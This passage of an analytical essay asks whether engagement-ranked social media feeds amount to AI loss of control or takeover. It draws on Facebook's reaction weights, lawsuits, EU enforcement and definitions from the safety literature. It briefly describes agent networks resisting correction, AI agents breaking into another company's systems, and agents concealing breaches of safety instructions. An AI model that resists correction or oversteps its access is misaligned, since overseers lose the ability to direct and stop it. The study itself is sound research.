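This proposal describes how a group could resist correction even though no member could do so alone, but it doesn't apply to every collection of narrow systems. The agents in the example can pass tasks to one another and use the results, whereas a petrol station's pricing program can only observe prices and set its own, so connecting a million of them would not produce a financial report. A ranking model could be a useful part of such a network, but the network's general ability would come from the agents that choose tasks and combine the parts. If the network resisted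 correction, it would do so as a general agent, as Ngo's argument implies.

This might be hard to recognize, because there would be no single product to test and perhaps no clear moment when it happened. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also think a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI. People can observe, limit and slow the exchanges between agents, or halt them in an emergency, but they can't easily do the same with the reasoning inside one system.

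## How well have people regained control of recommender systems so far?

A network of agents that resists correction is still hypothetical, but companies, courts, governments and users have already tried to correct recommender systems. Their attempts partly test the lock-in claim. If feeds were already locked in, people with the authority to change them would fail when they tried. If they succeed when they try, but seldom try, the obstacle is something other than lock-in.

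### Facebook and the angry reaction

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts that drew comments and reshares, and presented the change as a correction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that passive viewing was bad for people and predicted that users would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) drew on internal documents for their *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

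Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Ignoring multipliers for how well people knew each other, a post with 20 likes and ten long, furious comments earned 320 points, compared with 200 for a post with 200 likes and no comments. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had become worse.

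The angry-face reaction shows how long one correction could take. The history below comes from *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on internal documents.

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes | What happened inside Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Staff suspected early on that favoring controversial posts could bring in spam and clickbait |
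| 2018 | 4 | Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but proposals to cut the weight failed twice |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stopped counting anger as a sign of what users want |

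After the last change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the *Post* made the original decision sound worse than it was, because the extra weight applied to all the new reactions, including "love". This is a fair defense of the 2017 decision, but it doesn't explain why Facebook kept the extra weight after the 2019 findings.

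The correction may have had so little downside because angry reactions were rare. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. They were concentrated on bad posts, so Facebook could demote those posts without changing most of the feed.

Facebook's formula gave extra weight to posts that were likely to be reshared through long chains of strangers. Staff found that removing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo Stepanov wrote in April 2020, he would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's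 measure of interactions. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of a similar idea, but only for political posts.

One obstacle was an ordinary design fault in Facebook's software. Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and could still reach the top of the feed after being halved. Staff could fix the fault once they knew about it.

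Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook capped the weight of live video at 60 times the value of a like, down from as much as 600. Changing the angry reaction's weight was no harder technically, but Facebook moved faster on live video because executives agreed there was an emergency.

### American lawsuits

Outsiders can't change a recommender system's weights themselves, so they have to persuade or force the company to do it. In the United States, they have mostly gone to court, usually on behalf of children.

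In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their services. It awarded her $6 million, a small sum for either company (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Damages alone don't require a company to redesign its feed, but thousands of similar claims are pending. A Kentucky school district settled its case against four companies for $27 million. The next school district's trial is scheduled for January 2027 (Daily Journal, *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether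 trial*).

A New Mexico case did lead to an order about design. In March a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta. In August the judge added $567 million, mostly to pay for young people's treatment, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

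The judge did not order Meta to change the ranking itself. According to AskFuzz's *Meta faces $567M penalty over teen mental health harms*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, he thought such an order would probably conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

The largest case ended in a settlement. A group of states sued Meta in October 2023, the trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled with 51 attorneys general eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) works through the terms:

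- **Time.** Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits.
- **Feed.** By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default. It must offer them the choice again every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off, and it may not favor either answer.
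- **Checks.** An independent auditor receives data on how well the measures work. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the auditor may take concerns directly to the states.
- **Money.** Meta pays at least $12.2 billion and at most $17.2 billion, nearly all of it over ten years.

The maximum payment is about $1.7 billion a year. Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so the maximum is less than three days of advertising revenue. The limits on use could matter more to the company than the money.

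These measures still leave the proxy in place. A two-hour daily limit removes much of Meta's reward for holding a teenager's attention longer, but Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement within those two hours. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the limit. Teenagers who want different ranking have to ask for it, and the measures do nothing for adults.

### Rivals and the First Amendment

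The settlement also addresses a collective action problem. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that when teenagers face limits on one app, "they simply move to another". If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, Meta's limit drops to one hour per app and two hours in total, and the nightly block grows to nine hours. Most of the gap between the minimum and maximum payments also depends on these rivals joining and meeting some further conditions about what they pay. Researchers quoted in Spangler's *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) said in late November that the deal would be effective only if the other three signed.

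This approach is sensible, and it also suits Meta, which doesn't want to lose teenagers to TikTok. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. TikTok has since settled separately with Alabama, on terms that Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, so it gains by persuading them to sign weak deals too.

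Keller sees these settlements as a way around the First Amendment, which rules out many of the laws that state legislators propose. Officials get by private agreement what they could not require by law, and users, including the children concerned, get no real chance to object.

Some laws restricting recommender systems may survive court challenges. In 2024, New York and California each passed a law against giving minors a feed ranked on their own behavior unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law go ahead, including the part about feeds, but blocked a rule about like counts. These laws come closer than the Meta settlement to replacing engagement as the target, because they make parents opt in to the ranked feed instead of making teenagers opt out.

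### Europe's slower and broader route

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems for adults as well. Platforms must explain the main factors in their rankings. The largest ones must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user, and must assess and reduce the risks their designs create. The judge in New Mexico thought he lacked authority over ranking, but the DSA gives that authority to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

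The Commission has used that authority slowly. It opened proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, according to IT-Online. Two years later, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July 2026 it made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, as NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports. On November 6, 2026, almost 33 months after opening the TikTok case, it issued another preliminary finding, about how the feed responds to interest in a subject such as sadness or body image by showing more and more of it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

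A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), which estimates that turnover at more than €30 billion. The maximum fine would therefore be at least €1.8 billion. The Commission also thinks TikTok must change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time. TikTok calls the February findings "categorically false" and promises to fight them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

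Part of the delay protects the company's right to answer the charges, which regulators should have to prove. But a three-year case is poorly suited to software that its owners can change every few weeks. By the time the Commission proves that a particular ranking was harmful, TikTok may no longer be using it. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that Amnesty International's studies of TikTok support the rabbit-hole finding, and wants clear binding rules instead of repairs to single features.

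### Blocks, bans and a forced sale

Governments have also removed platforms, or taken them from their owners. The four cases below had quite different aims, and only Australia acted mainly because of the product's effects on users.

| Who acted | What changed | How long it took | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian Supreme Court judge, 2024 | Internet providers blocked X, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X gave in and returned | 39 days | X paid fines, and millions of people lost access |
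| Nepal's government, 2025 | Providers blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, for failing to register. The government soon reversed the block | 4 days | Police killed 19 people on the first day of mass protests, and more than 70 people died in the unrest |
| US Congress and president, 2024–2026 | ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, gave up control of the US business to a joint venture and kept just under 20% of it | 21 months from the law to the deal | The app went dark for less than a day, and the president repeatedly postponed enforcement |
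| Australia's parliament, 2024–2025 | Major platforms may no longer let people under 16 hold accounts | About a year from the law to its start | Teenagers lost their accounts, and adults may face age checks |

The network blocks in Brazil and Nepal worked immediately. However well a recommender holds users' attention, it has no way to prevent an internet provider from blocking its traffic. Later events in both countries depended on what people did.

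Nepal's ban failed because the public wouldn't accept it. Many families depend on these platforms to talk to relatives who work abroad. But young Nepalis were also already angry about corruption and unemployment, and videos of politicians' children living in luxury had spread widely in the weeks before. Many protesters saw the ban as an attempt to silence them. The prime minister resigned the day after the killings. The people who defended the platforms were trying to bring their government under control, so it would be odd to count this as a case of a society losing control to its recommender systems.

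The judge in Brazil's case wanted X to remove particular accounts, and X's owner called that censorship. A state that can switch off a feed can use that power to correct a harmful feed or to punish a company for disobeying, and the same order may do both.

The TikTok sale shows that a government can separate a recommender from its owner even when the owner and a rival power object. But Congress acted out of concern about Chinese influence, not engagement. The new owners said they would retrain the recommender on American users' data, but they have as much reason as ByteDance to keep those users watching.

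Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 is the best test of switching a system off for the users' own sake. In January 2026, about a month after the ban took effect, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies can act on a large scale when the law requires it, but we can learn little from it about what the children did next. They may have opened new accounts, moved to apps that the law doesn't cover, or stopped using social media. The ban also doesn't change how platforms will rank content for them once they turn 16.

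### Why users stay on platforms they would like to see gone

People who dislike a feed enough can leave it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this limits the harm, because users who expect a visit to be worthless stay away. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether staying away protects people.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. In this kind of experiment, researchers offer a randomly chosen payment, and a student whose stated minimum is below it deactivates the account and receives the money. Students therefore have a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who exaggerates their minimum risks missing a payment they would have accepted.

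The Hamilton Project, a policy group, summarizes the results for TikTok users:

| Situation | Average value of TikTok to a user for four weeks |
|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | $55 |
| The user leaves after many others on campus have left | $39 |
| Everyone on campus leaves together | −$24 |

The minus sign means that users would have paid $24 to have the platform switched off for the whole campus, themselves included. The third row suggests that these students use TikTok largely because being the only person without it is worse than having it. An economist who looked only at the first row would conclude that TikTok makes them better off.

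The middle row shows why users don't escape the trap on their own. Even when many others had left, users still wanted $39 to leave too. If a campaign persuaded half the campus to quit, the rest would therefore find it easier to leave but, on average, still wouldn't want to. Everyone has to leave at once, which usually requires a rule.

The experiment covers only students and a single month, and people who would enjoy a month without TikTok might not vote to abolish it. The ranking may not be what creates the trap, since a chronological TikTok that all one's friends used could be just as hard to quit alone. Still, the result casts doubt on the protection that Kleinberg and colleagues' model relies on, and it gives a better argument for Australia's approach than the number of closed accounts does. A law that reached every child would put them all in the situation in the table's third row, whereas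 a parent who takes away one child's phone puts that child in the first.

### Ranking for something else

Platforms could also keep the feed and change what it optimizes. One option is to rank posts by stated preference, meaning whether users say they want more like them. Another, often called bridging, is to rank posts highly only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of them.

A simple version scores each post by the lower of its approval rates in two political groups. The numbers here are invented.

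| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Report on a town budget | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Cat video | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With groups of equal size, ranking by average approval puts the attack above the budget report, and ranking by agreement reverses that order. The cat video ranks first either way. The platform loses five approvals per hundred viewers when it shows the budget report instead of the attack. Ranking by agreement reduces the reward for attacking the other side, but it doesn't measure importance or truth, and a true report that one side hates would rank low.

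X already uses a more refined version to decide which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, appear under posts. Its software fits this model to people's ratings of the notes:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. If left-leaning raters approve of a note and right-leaning raters reject it, this term accounts for the split, and the note's quality score stays low. A note normally appears only if that score passes a threshold. X uses this method to choose which notes to show, but ranks the posts themselves mainly by engagement.

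Trials suggest that platforms can change their feeds without losing much engagement. The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested changed the time people spent on each platform by less than half a minute a day. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by users' stated preferences made the feed less angry but more one-sided. That experiment was too small to measure a long-term loss of engagement. When Facebook gave the anger reaction zero weight in its ranking, engagement apparently did not fall.

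Small losses may look different to a company like Kuaishou, which can measure tiny changes in retention and will notice them. Zuckerberg would accept the reshare change only if it involved no material tradeoff. If managers apply that rule to every proposal, they will accept only corrections without such a tradeoff and refuse the others, however much good those would do per minute of use lost.

### Where the resistance came from

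No recommender system in these cases acted to prevent its own correction, so opposition by the AI is the only one of Clarke's five mechanisms for lock-in without an example here. The closest things to resistance from the software were scores with no upper limit and a ranking so complicated that, as one former employee told Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook didn't understand how its change might backfire. X's algorithm also changes whom people follow, and that effect remains after they turn it off. All three problems make correction harder to get right, but they don't prevent people from attempting it.

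The systems' owners were the more serious obstacle. Facebook's staff identified the problem with angry reactions and proposed a fix, but waited more than a year for permission to make it. Managers, not the ranking model, had a stake in keeping the model's weights, because their targets depended on them. The risk of losing users to rivals strengthened the managers' position.

College students were trapped on social media by their peers' use of it, while users in Nepal rebelled against a social media ban. American free-speech law prevents some useful corrections to feeds, but it also stops a government from ordering a feed to favor its supporters. Making feeds easier to correct therefore requires deciding who should be able to correct them.

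The record is therefore weak evidence of lock-in and no evidence of firm control. People limited hours of use, edited ranking weights, changed platforms' owners and closed accounts. Except in the laws on minors' feeds, nobody required a platform to stop using engagement as its default target, so we still don't know how hard that would be. The corrections were also slow. The states, for example, took 34 months to reach their settlement with Meta.

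Some of that slowness may be reasonable, because the harm from feeds is much less obvious than the crashes that set off trading halts. A society that hesitates to redesign its media on disputed evidence may be cautious rather than unable to act, and it is difficult to tell which from the outside.

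## Is this AI takeover or a different kind of risk?

People have been able to correct feeds, though slowly and only in part. The narrow scenario describes a risk like the one in a hypothetical country where people can no longer do this. Most citizens there get their news from a few feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, and for thirty years public debate has followed whatever those feeds reward. Users, legislators and even the companies' executives have tried to change the ranking, and every attempt has failed. If only one company changes its feed, its users move to the others. Courts strike down new laws, and politicians who oppose the feeds rarely win elections. The software only ranks posts, and it has never hidden anything from its engineers or tried to stop them from editing it.

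If loss of control means people's lasting inability to correct or redirect the systems that shape their society, the country in this example has lost control, because the example is defined that way. The answer is different under other definitions, mostly because they differ on whether the AI itself has to do anything.

### Does takeover require a system that seeks power?

Clarke and Martin define AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. This definition doesn't require the systems to seize power. Clarke and Martin count Part I of Christiano's essay as takeover, even though its systems gain power only because people keep delegating work to them.

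It is debatable whether the feeds in the imaginary country make decisions in this sense. They choose which posts a voter sees, but voters still choose the government, and the government decides whether to go to war. One could reply that a feed that determines what everybody argues about influences the future more than any single law. It is also debatable whether ranking software has goals or only a target that its designers gave it. Clarke and Martin would probably say this isn't takeover, since they thought takeover by non-agentic systems implausible.

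Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) analyzes a more specific danger, that some AI systems might seek power in unintended ways and together permanently disempower nearly everyone. He argues that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build systems with the three properties in the table below. He also argues that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways may be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to use. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

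| Property | Does a ranking model have it? |
|---|---|
| Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy or persuasion | Arguably. No human editor could choose posts for a billion people, but choosing posts is only a part of persuasion |
| Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world | Not if it is myopic. A long-horizon system comes closer, within its own domain |
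| Strategic awareness: its model represents what it would gain from power over people | No. It has no representation of legislators, owners or its own replacement |

None of these three properties requires general ability, so a narrow system could qualify. A narrow system for planning military campaigns, for example, might have all three. Ranking software doesn't qualify because it doesn't seek power.

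Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up or contain but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would actively work against the people trying to contain it. The feeds in the imaginary country are much more like the contamination. Carlsmith later told Clarke and Martin that he meant his analysis to cover basically all the scenarios they had compared, slow or fast and with one system or many, provided that the systems end up seeking power and that this leads to existential catastrophe. On his account, then, a takeover can involve many systems.

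### Can people lose control if no AI gains it?

The best-known definitions of loss of control also concern the behavior of AI systems. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes general-purpose AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the newest edition's definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

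In the imaginary country it is that hard, but the feeds aren't general-purpose AI. The newest edition also separates active loss of control, where AI systems undermine people's control, from passive loss of control, where society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. It mainly discusses the active kind. The imaginary country is a fairly good example of the passive kind, except that its software is narrow.

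The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception and power-seeking as possible causes but doesn't include them in the definition. The feeds would also come close to meeting this definition if the code applied to narrow systems.

A newer definition followed an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, announced its assessment in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The announcement defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A feed is autonomous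 in the everyday sense that nobody approves each post it shows, but the panel is mainly concerned with agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

According to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, people could lose control when a system has the wrong goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in an environment that doesn't stop it. The feeds have the wrong goal and are good at achieving it. They can't resist correction themselves, so all the resistance has to come from their environment, meaning the courts, rival companies and frightened politicians.

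Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people instead. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
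- smaller goals that fit the larger ones

Suppose citizens of the imaginary country want cleaner rivers. Reports on water quality draw few replies, so hardly anyone sees them, and the sensing part of the loop fails. If an angry dispute about one polluter draws all the attention, the deciding part fails too. No AI system has gained control of the rivers, but Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI can be enough for people to lose control.

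They also describe control by who has it and at what level. This is more informative than a single verdict for the whole country, because citizens may have lost control of public debate but kept control of their food supply, and shareholders may reliably get their dividends while everyone else loses.

The disadvantage is that the definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible and require nothing close to superintelligence. A city that repeatedly fails to make its buses run on time has lost some control in their sense. The imaginary country has also lost control, but how alarming that is depends on how bad the loss is and how long it will last. Stix and colleagues, whose work Chin and colleagues summarize, use these two scales, severity and persistence. The country's loss is highly persistent, and its severity depends on which problems its citizens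 can no longer solve.

### Slow collapse

A badly informed society might also be more vulnerable to a later catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from many AI systems interact and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

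Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who distrust one another can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this story, manipulation makes the blackout much harder to recover from but doesn't cause it.

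Public debate in the imaginary country is damaged, but there has been no triggering event or collapse. The country therefore faces an accumulative risk but has not suffered an accumulative catastrophe. If it stayed prosperous and stable forever but could never have a better debate, it would fit neither of Kasirzadeh's types. It might still fit the broader definition of existential catastrophe that Kasirzadeh borrows, which is an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. That outcome would be closer to Christiano's "whimper" than a collapse would be.

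Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed, yet humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

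Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for early warning signs, but acknowledges that they still have to develop and validate the models needed to do this. Until they do, the accumulative hypothesis is a reason to worry about feeds, but researchers can't use it to tell how much feeds add to the risk.

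### Structure and responsibility

Two other classifications sort risks by the cause of the harm and leave open whether anything has taken over. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observe that people usually divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a malicious user or a faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

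The imaginary country meets this test, because a company that fixes its own feed only loses its users. But competition could also push companies to release power-seeking agents before they are safe, so a structural risk can also lead to takeover.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify societal harms with a decision tree. It starts by asking whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, and the flash crash of 2010 is their real example. If there is such a group, the type depends on what it expected and wanted:

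- **Type 2:** it didn't expect a major impact on society.
- **Type 3:** it expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
- **Type 4:** it anticipated harm and went ahead for another reason, such as profit.
- **Types 5 and 6:** it intended harm, as a criminal group or as a state.

The imaginary country is a Type 1 case because it has several competing companies. If one company owned all the feeds, the case would be Type 3 until the company understood the harm and Type 4 after that. Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions arguably moved from Type 3 to Type 4 in 2019, when its data scientists confirmed the link with misinformation and proposals to cut the weight failed. The formula did not change, so this classification depends on what people know as well as on the technology.

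| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the imaginary country |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Martin: takeover | AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions | Probably not, because people still make most of those decisions |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking AI | Planning, strategically aware systems seek power and permanently disempower nearly everyone | No |
| International AI Safety Report: loss of control | General-purpose AI is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, because feeds are narrow. Close to passive loss of control |
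| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: loss of control | People can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Unclear, because it depends on the meaning of "autonomous" |
| Chin and colleagues: loss of control | People can't set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, at the level of public debate |
| Kasirzadeh: decisive risk | An abrupt event causes extinction or unrecoverable decline | No |
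| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk | Smaller harms build up until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse | A contributing harm, but no collapse |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: structural risk | Changing one agent's behavior leaves the risk about the same | Yes |
| Critch and Russell: responsibility | Depends on who created the technology and what they expected | Type 1, or Type 3 or 4 if one company owned every feed |

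On most of these accounts, the imaginary country hasn't suffered an AI takeover. Clarke and Martin's definition provides the strongest case for using the term, but only if influence over what people discuss counts as a kind of decision-making.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

Expert opinion on the scenario is also hard to interpret without knowing which definition the experts had in mind. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents judged how likely each of five scenarios was as the cause of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a sixth option for any other cause.

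The mean answer for Part I of Christiano's essay was about 18%. The survey described a world in which AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future. The description didn't specify whether the systems were narrow or general, so a respondent could have counted the imaginary country, a world run by general agents, or both. It also set a lower bar than Carlsmith's, which is the loss of nearly all influence.

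The 18% is the probability of the scenario if AI causes an existential catastrophe, not the overall probability that the scenario will happen. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and gave Part I 18%, would put the chance of a Part I catastrophe at 1.8%.

The average also hides a lot of disagreement. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so a minority of high answers pulled up the mean for Part I. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty). The "other" option had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never appeared in public.

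The respondents had also chosen to work on AI safety or governance, and they answered before Critch published the Production Web and before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Still, the survey shows that specialists took Christiano's scenario seriously in 2020.

### Whose control is lost?

The narrow AI systems in this scenario are not agents that would resist correction, but the companies that own them may be. A company that owns a ranking model, for example, can plan years ahead, hire lawyers, lobby a legislature and choose what the model optimizes.

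If so, the feeds could give some people power over others, much as newspapers did for their owners. Most of the resistance to correcting real feeds fits this description, because it came from managers and owners. Carlsmith also counts organizations made up largely of people, such as companies and nations, as human agents, though he adds that this doesn't make them harmless. A company that used its feed to win elections would be gaining power for humans, so on his account this wouldn't be an AI takeover.

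This fits the imaginary country less well, because its executives have tried to change the ranking and failed. They may still get rich from the feeds, but they can't use them to steer public debate where they want.

Another possibility is that the company is an agent in its own right, with people as its parts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that groups can be agents. To see why somebody might believe this, suppose that three managers agree to change the ranking only if it harms users and the company can afford the change.

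| | Does the ranking harm users? | Can the company afford to change it? | Should the company change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent, so the company needs a procedure for reaching a decision. The procedure affects the outcome, and it can stay in place after all three managers have left. If the managers vote only on the last question, the company keeps a ranking that most of them consider harmful and most consider affordable to change. If they vote on the two reasons and accept what follows, the company makes a change that most of them oppose. An outsider who knows the managers' views on all three questions still needs to know the procedure to work out the company's decision.

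This would mean that replacing the people at the top may achieve little in a loss of control. Critch and Russell make a similar point about whole industries. People built the fossil fuel industry, but it is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation.

But groups still depend on their members. Carlsmith points out that human abilities limit today's companies and human values guide them, in ways that wouldn't apply to a company without humans. Managers can leak documents, refuse orders or change the procedure. These safeguards would weaken as software replaced the managers, and at some point the company could no longer accurately be called a human agent. The companies in the Production Web story have passed that point, while those in the imaginary country haven't, since people still run them.

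A third explanation is that competition leaves managers little choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018. Its sensors detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit.

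The Uber crash shows how strong competitive pressure can be and why it rarely explains everything. Nobody at Uber wanted the crash, and a more cautious engineer might have lost out to a less cautious one. But the engineers chose to switch off the brake, and the chief executive could have rewarded safety. Similarly, a manager who says that rivals would gain if the company made its feed less addictive may be right, or may be making an excuse.

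These three explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a determined new owner bought one of the feeds and ordered a change:

- If the feed is mainly an instrument of its owner, the change happens and lasts.
- If the company's procedures are the obstacle, the order gets lost among targets, bonuses and committees, and the old ranking gradually returns.
- If competition is the obstacle, the change happens but the users leave.

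Real social media feeds have shown signs of all three. Elon Musk changed a great deal at Twitter after buying it. Facebook's managers delayed staff proposals on angry reactions. Meta's settlement with the US states partly depends on whether its rivals accept similar limits. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the alternative rankings in recent trials barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms.

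### What depends on the label

If the feeds were power-seeking AI, the priority would be to stop or retrain them before they became capable enough to resist. That wouldn't help the imaginary country, because its engineers can already switch off any feed, and the users would then move to another one with the same target.

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two types of existential risk. Decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. Accumulative risks call for many regulators that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for threats to the whole banking system. A treaty on superintelligence would probably not cover the algorithms that run news feeds.

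In Europe, the label already affects which rules apply. The code of practice that deals with loss of control covers general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act covers recommender systems and treats them as a source of risks that each platform must reduce. A company could follow both sets of rules without anyone checking whether the public could still change the feeds.

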